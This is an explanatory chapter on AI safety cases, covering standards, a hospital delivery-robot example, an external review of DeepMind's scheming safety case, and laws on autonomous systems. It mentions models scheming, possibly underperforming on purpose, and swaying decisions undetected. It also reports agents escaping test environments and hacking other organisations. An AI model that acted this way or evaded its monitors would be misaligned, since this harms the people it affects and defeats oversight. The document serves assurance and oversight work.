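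## What safety evidence do reviewers and regulators require?

Proofs, road miles, test scores and monitors each address part of the danger, so somebody has to explain what they show together. In many industries that means writing a safety case, a practice British nuclear regulators formally introduced in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Legal requirements vary more, with some governments examining the evidence before anyone uses the system and others mostly acting after something has gone wrong.

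### A safety case for the delivery robot

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the robot stops before it hits anyone". Evidence is something people can check, such as a test result. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, and it is easy to leave out. Feakins and colleagues found a published AI safety case that gave evidence for the claim "poses no risk of novel cyberattack" but no argument connecting the two.

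Suppose the maker of the hospital's planning robot claims that the robot will seriously injure someone on fewer than one in a million trips on two named adult floors. A year of 7,300 trips without a serious injury can't show this, so the maker splits the claim into smaller ones.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Argument |
|---|---|---|
| The sensor misses fewer than one person in 10,000 | 30,000 trials with dummies and no misses | The dummies stood, sat and lay in the same light and at the same distances as real patients |
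| If the sensor misses someone, the bumper switch prevents serious injury at least 499 times in 500 | 1,500 slow collisions with a dummy and no dangerous impact | The dummy is as fragile as a frail patient, and the robot is never faster than this near people |
| The two devices fail independently | Wiring diagrams and an inspection | No single fault or spilled drink can disable both |

If the robot comes close to five people on each trip, the chance of a serious injury per trip is below

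$$5\times\frac{1}{10{,}000}\times\frac{1}{500}=\frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

A good reviewer would accept the multiplication but question the last column. For example, perhaps no dummy resembled a fallen patient lying under a blanket. Safety engineers call such a reason for doubt a *defeater*. The case also covers only collisions, so it is no evidence that the robot delivers the right medicine.

Lee and colleagues explain that traditional safety cases rely on predictable systems, so the case for a system that selects its own actions needs some extra parts:

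- **Limits on operating conditions.** The planner might choose a corridor with glass doors, which the sensor trials didn't include. The case has to say where the robot may go, and what keeps it there.
- **Evidence about learned components.** If a neural network detects people, reviewers need to know who appeared in its training data and how it did on people who didn't.
- **Triggers that end the case's validity.** These could include a software update, a move to another ward, a near miss, or a visitor who runs faster than the stopping calculation allows.

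Triggers are especially important when a product depends on another company's AI model. Lee and colleagues point out that the supplier may update such a model outside the owner's control. A hospital's safety case could then suddenly become invalid even though the hospital changed nothing.

### What the main standards cover

| Standard | Edition | Subject | Does it assume fixed behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|
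| ISO 26262 | Second, 2018; a third is in preparation | Harm from faults in a road vehicle's electronics and software | Mostly yes; engineers judge faults against a function they have specified |
| ISO 21448 | First, 2022 | Harm from a road vehicle that has no fault but can't cope with a situation | Partly; engineers define the function, but not every situation it will meet |
| UL 4600 | Third, 2023 | The safety case for a whole autonomous product | No; the case has to cover learned components, updates and surprises |
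| AMLAS, from the University of York | 2021 | The safety argument for one learned component | Partly; nobody writes the behaviour, but training stops before use |

Under ISO 26262, engineers score each hazard for severity (1 to 3), exposure (1 to 4) and controllability (1 to 3), where higher is worse. The scores are in effect added together. A total of 7 puts the hazard at level A, 8 at B, 9 at C and 10 at D, which demands the most rigorous work. A fault that could kill someone in everyday driving gets the top scores for severity and exposure. If almost any driver could easily correct it, the total is 8, which is level B. In a taxi with nobody at the wheel, the same fault also scores 3 for controllability, which brings the total to 10 and puts it at level D.

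Severity also depends on the setting. In Siddique's example, a humanoid robot's arm moves unexpectedly. The severity is low in a supervised factory cell, high in a rehabilitation clinic, and critical in the home of someone with dementia who may not react to a warning. A maker that moves its robot from the factory to the home therefore can't keep the factory severity rating.

If a robotaxi drives into a closed lane while its software is working as designed, it has no fault as ISO 26262 defines the term. ISO 21448 covers such cases. It classifies situations by whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous, and calls for evidence that the unknown hazardous ones are rare enough. This is reasonable, but the evidence is hard to produce because engineers have to find situations nobody has thought of.

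UL 4600 comes closest to what an autonomous system needs. It lists many topics that a safety case must either address or justify omitting, and it requires measurements during use that reveal when an assumption has failed. It sets no pass mark, so two companies could follow it and accept quite different risks. AMLAS covers a single component in more detail. It guides engineers from a safety requirement, such as detecting a patient on the floor three metres away, through training data and tests to the finished product.

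ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles, and ISO/TS 5083, published in 2025, covers automated driving systems. Neither would help much with a general-purpose AI agent, because all of these methods depend on someone being able to describe the product's job.

### DeepMind's safety case and its reviewers

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case about scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims the developer did not intend. It mainly covered Gemini 2.5 Pro, and its top-level claim was that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". The claim was well chosen because it did not require DeepMind to show that the model's aims were good.

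Write $H$ for "the model can cause severe harm", $S$ for "it is as stealthy as the best humans" and $A$ for "it understands its own situation well enough". DeepMind's argument was then roughly

$$H\Rightarrow(S\wedge A),\qquad \neg S\vee\neg A,\qquad\text{therefore}\ \neg H$$

Severe harm requires both abilities, and tests suggest that the model lacks at least one of them. The logic is valid, so any weakness has to be in the premises or in what the terms mean.

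Six reviewers examined the case for about a day a week over three months. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, praise its clear structure and DeepMind's decision to publish its tests. They also list much that a reviewer in an established industry would expect and that they could not find:

| Item | What the reviewers found |
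|---|---|
| System definition | Tests of the model alone, with no description of the tools, memory, permissions and monitors it would have in use |
| Setting | "Internal deployment", which could mean DeepMind or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees |
| Hazard log | Prose about sabotage of code, research and decisions, without severity ratings or an argument that the list was complete |
| Risk target | None, and no definition of "severe harm" |
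| Residual risk (what remains after safeguards) | No estimate, although DeepMind had listed unresolved doubts itself |
| Period of validity | "Immediate successors" within four months, with no measurable limits |

The lack of a system definition may be the most damaging gap. The reviewers wrote their own description of a deployed system, with 11 components, and DeepMind's tests covered only the language model. Memory could let a system gradually learn about its surroundings, and a series of harmless-looking actions could add up to something that no monitor flags. A language model that fails a test of awareness or stealth by itself might therefore do better as part of the full system.

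The reviewers also doubted that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. DeepMind had reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled humans from doing such harm. The reviewers' main counterexample was the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024, when a faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost Britain alone an estimated $2 billion or more. The update did this damage without any concealment, because it went out through a trusted channel and the usual checks failed.

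This is a strong counterexample to the top-level claim, which covers severe harm of any kind. It is weaker against the narrower claim about scheming that DeepMind makes in most of its text, because an accident doesn't show how easily a saboteur would escape notice. The reviewers' other main example, Knight Capital, doesn't meet their own threshold for severe harm, which is $1 billion, 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. They put the firm's loss at just over $460 million.

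On the second premise, the reviewers thought the tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini isn't reliably stealthy on DeepMind's tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacks that ability in real use. DeepMind had not ruled out that the model was deliberately underperforming. The reviewers also noted that in DeepMind's tests, current models swayed decisions without being detected 35% to 56% of the time.

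Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers supply the missing documents and say which decision the case supports, what would overturn its conclusion, and which changes would invalidate it. Trusted reviewers should be able to run tests themselves and read the model's transcripts. If some evidence must stay secret, the developer should say that it exists and what part it plays. Barrett and colleagues also want the case's author to be the company instead of named employees, partly because people find it uncomfortable to criticise coworkers.

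The review judged DeepMind by a demanding standard. The reviewers couldn't tell whether the company had used the case to decide on a deployment or had published it as research, and a research sketch wouldn't normally include a full hazard log. They had little contact with DeepMind, which may have had documents they didn't see. They say the gaps reflect the state of the field.

### Is there enough failure data?

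Developers can reply that reviewers are asking for numbers nobody has. A carmaker can estimate how often a sensor breaks because millions are in use. Nobody has a comparable record of severe harm from AI models that scheme, so any failure rate would be largely a guess. Lee and colleagues accept that discussions of AI risk mostly infer severity instead of observing it, which makes it hard to set an acceptable limit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) suggests that analysing these risks may require methods still under development.

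The reply is right about residual risk, but that doesn't excuse the other gaps. A developer can list the tools its model can use and the ways the model could do harm without failure data. A risk target is a decision about how much risk to accept. Aviation authorities chose a limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours even though nobody could show that software met it.

Even for residual risk, a developer could give a wide range and explain where it came from. Feakins and colleagues consider this kind of analysis feasible for frontier AI. But a manager may remember the number and forget how weak the evidence was, in which case saying "we don't know" would be safer than giving a precise guess.

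Developers seem to have done less than the data would allow. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored every company below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development. Several also measure their risk against competitors' risk, so standards could fall across the industry without any company breaking its own rules.

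### Reusable templates

Lee and colleagues propose safety case templates so that each developer doesn't have to invent the structure. A template provides the outline, and smaller "patterns" supply arguments for recurring problems. The four patterns cover capabilities that developers discover only after training, tasks with no agreed right answer, systems that keep changing, and risks with a set limit.

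The pattern for tasks with no right answer compares the AI with whatever it replaces. Lee and colleagues try out their approach on a government system that evaluates bids for contracts. For the hospital, the claim might be that the robot injures no more people per delivery than porters with trolleys do. Such claims are much easier to support than "the robot is safe", but their strength depends on the quality of the comparison. Often nobody has certified the old method either.

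Feakins and colleagues are wary of turning safety cases into fixed rules, because the method is supposed to let engineers fit the argument to the system. A form with a box for every topic also encourages people to fill in the boxes instead of working out an argument. Still, a template with a "system definition" section would have made DeepMind's most serious omission hard to overlook. Templates seem most useful after engineers have worked out their own argument, as a check for what is missing.

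### Do safety cases encourage confirmation bias?

People who must argue that a system is safe tend to notice the evidence that it is. The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In September 2006, one caught fire over Afghanistan after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a recent safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found in 2009 that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because the type had flown for about 30 years. The contractor had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified.

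According to Feakins and colleagues, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that AI safety cases have bad effects on how people think and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case does collect evidence, from the first design decisions until the system goes out of use. They blame the problem on cases that developers write after training, which amount to saying that nobody found anything wrong. They argue that an aircraft is safe mainly because of how engineers designed it, not because it didn't crash in tests.

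That defence is convincing about how safety cases should work, but the Nimrod team was supposed to work that way too. Some protection has to come from people who gain nothing from a favourable answer. Barrett and colleagues followed Leveson's advice and set out to show that the system was *not* safe. They wrote three "counter-cases" against DeepMind's reliance on test scores, on human oversight, and on evidence about the model without evidence about the organisation.

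They also recommend that reviewers list the dangers themselves before reading the developer's list. Siddique, one of the reviewers, recommends something similar for engineers who use AI to draft a hazard analysis. By his estimate, engineers who see the draft first spend 60% to 70% of their effort checking it. They may also doubt a hazard they found themselves if the AI didn't mention it.

Separate lists have another advantage, because they let people estimate how many hazards everyone has missed. Biologists use the same method to count the fish in a lake. If the developer lists $n_1$ hazards, the reviewers list $n_2$, and $m$ appear on both lists, the total number is roughly

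$$N\approx\frac{n_1n_2}{m}$$

If one team lists 40 hazards, the other lists 30, and 24 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 50. Together the teams have found 46, so about four are missing. The true number is probably higher, because both teams find the obvious hazards and may miss the same ones. If the reviewers read the developer's list first, the overlap is almost useless for estimating the total.

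Independence doesn't guarantee a good review. The defence company QinetiQ was the Nimrod project's independent safety adviser, and Haddon-Cave found that it had failed to do its job properly. A reviewer also needs enough time and access, and the power to delay the project.

### What the law requires, and when

| Route | Who must show what | Before or after deployment? |
|---|---|---|
| US road vehicles | The manufacturer certifies that the vehicle meets federal safety standards | Mostly after, through recalls; some states require a permit first |
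| UK road vehicles | A company satisfies the government that the vehicle can drive itself safely and legally | Before |
| UN rules for automated driving | The manufacturer presents a safety case and passes an audit of how it manages safety | Before, in countries that approve vehicle types; monitoring continues afterwards |
| EU Machinery Regulation | The manufacturer shows that the machine meets safety requirements; an outside body checks certain learned safety functions | Before |
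| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | The developer assesses and reduces serious risks, and reports serious incidents | The duties start before release, but no approval is necessary; investigations and fines come after |
| White House accord | Six AI companies open their safety controls to an auditor and a board committee | No approval; the commitments are voluntary |
| Autonomous weapons | Governments review their own weapons | Usually before use, with no international approval |

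American federal law doesn't require anyone to approve a car's driving software before sale. Federal standards mostly cover equipment such as brakes and airbags, and the regulator can order a recall if a defect appears. States control who may operate driverless cars, so California could bar Waymo from its freeways. This arrangement let companies drive the millions of miles that now provide the best evidence of safety, but the public shared the risk.

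Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires self-driving vehicles to be authorised before they are used. An authorised vehicle has to help achieve a level of safety at least as high as that of "careful and competent" human drivers. This standard is stricter than one based on the average driver, but it is harder to test against without a crash rate for careful drivers. The government has planned to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027, with smaller taxi and bus services starting earlier.

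The UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted its first rules for fully driverless vehicles on 24 June 2026, and they take effect in January 2027 (The Straits Times, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, 2026). The required evidence includes virtual, track and road tests (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026), and manufacturers must show that their virtual testing tools are credible (UN News, 2026). According to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, the rules rely more on the safety case and on monitoring in use than on strict pass-or-fail tests. This approach suits driverless cars because nobody can list every situation they will meet, but it leaves a lot to the judgement of whoever reviews the safety case.

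Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026) quotes a UN official as saying that the United States, China, the EU, Japan, Britain and Canada have endorsed the rules. The effect of endorsement varies by country. The UN forum adopted two versions, one for countries that approve vehicles before sale and one that also suits countries like the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. US endorsement commits the government to consider the rules but doesn't make them federal law. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), from the motoring federation FIA, calls the rules the beginning of a framework, not a definitive validation of the technology.

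In the EU, the hospital robot would come under the Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027. An outside body must assess a machine whose safety functions rely on machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour". If a neural network decides when the robot must stop for a person, the maker may need that assessment, although "self-evolving" is a poor description of a network that stopped learning before it left the factory. If a simple laser scanner and a verified monitor make that decision instead, the maker can usually assess the robot without an outside body, even if a neural network plans the route. The rule gives makers a good reason to keep machine learning out of safety functions.

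The AI Act adds duties for AI in high-risk uses, which may include safety functions. These duties were originally due to begin in August 2026, or in August 2027 for AI built into products like machinery. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, with the duties for AI in products starting no later than August 2028.

The AI Act's first serious test for the most capable general-purpose models concerns events before release, when agents at OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from test environments and hacked other organisations. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission is preparing formal investigations, which could open in December or January. Officially, the Commission has only asked for information and is assessing the replies. It can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

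The Act exempts research, and lawyers disagree about whether it covers incidents during testing (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). People familiar with the matter say the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The York researchers' criticism of AI safety cases applies here too, because a law or safety case that starts at release can miss harm that a system does during testing.

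International law has no approval process for autonomous weapons. States that have joined a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions must check whether a new weapon would be lawful, but they do this themselves and rarely publish the result. The United States hasn't joined, but Pentagon policy requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. In November 2026 governments in Geneva agreed to start drafting international rules. The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) that experts have two years to produce a text and governments haven't decided whether it will be binding.

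The United States has no federal law requiring outside audits of frontier AI. In September, President Trump and leading AI companies signed an accord that The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) describes as voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of the accord's terms as telling companies to police themselves. Under a timeline the White House announced on 3 December, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. Each will also aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance by the January date.

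Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The order of the dates is also odd, because a company can hire its auditor a month before it has the standards to audit, and the board could meet on the day those standards take effect. The review of DeepMind's safety case took about four person-months for one round of comments on one kind of risk. Six people working full time would need roughly three weeks for the same work. An auditor who starts on 31 December could therefore give the board a careful opinion on one safety case by the end of January, but is unlikely to be able to do so for everything a frontier company does.
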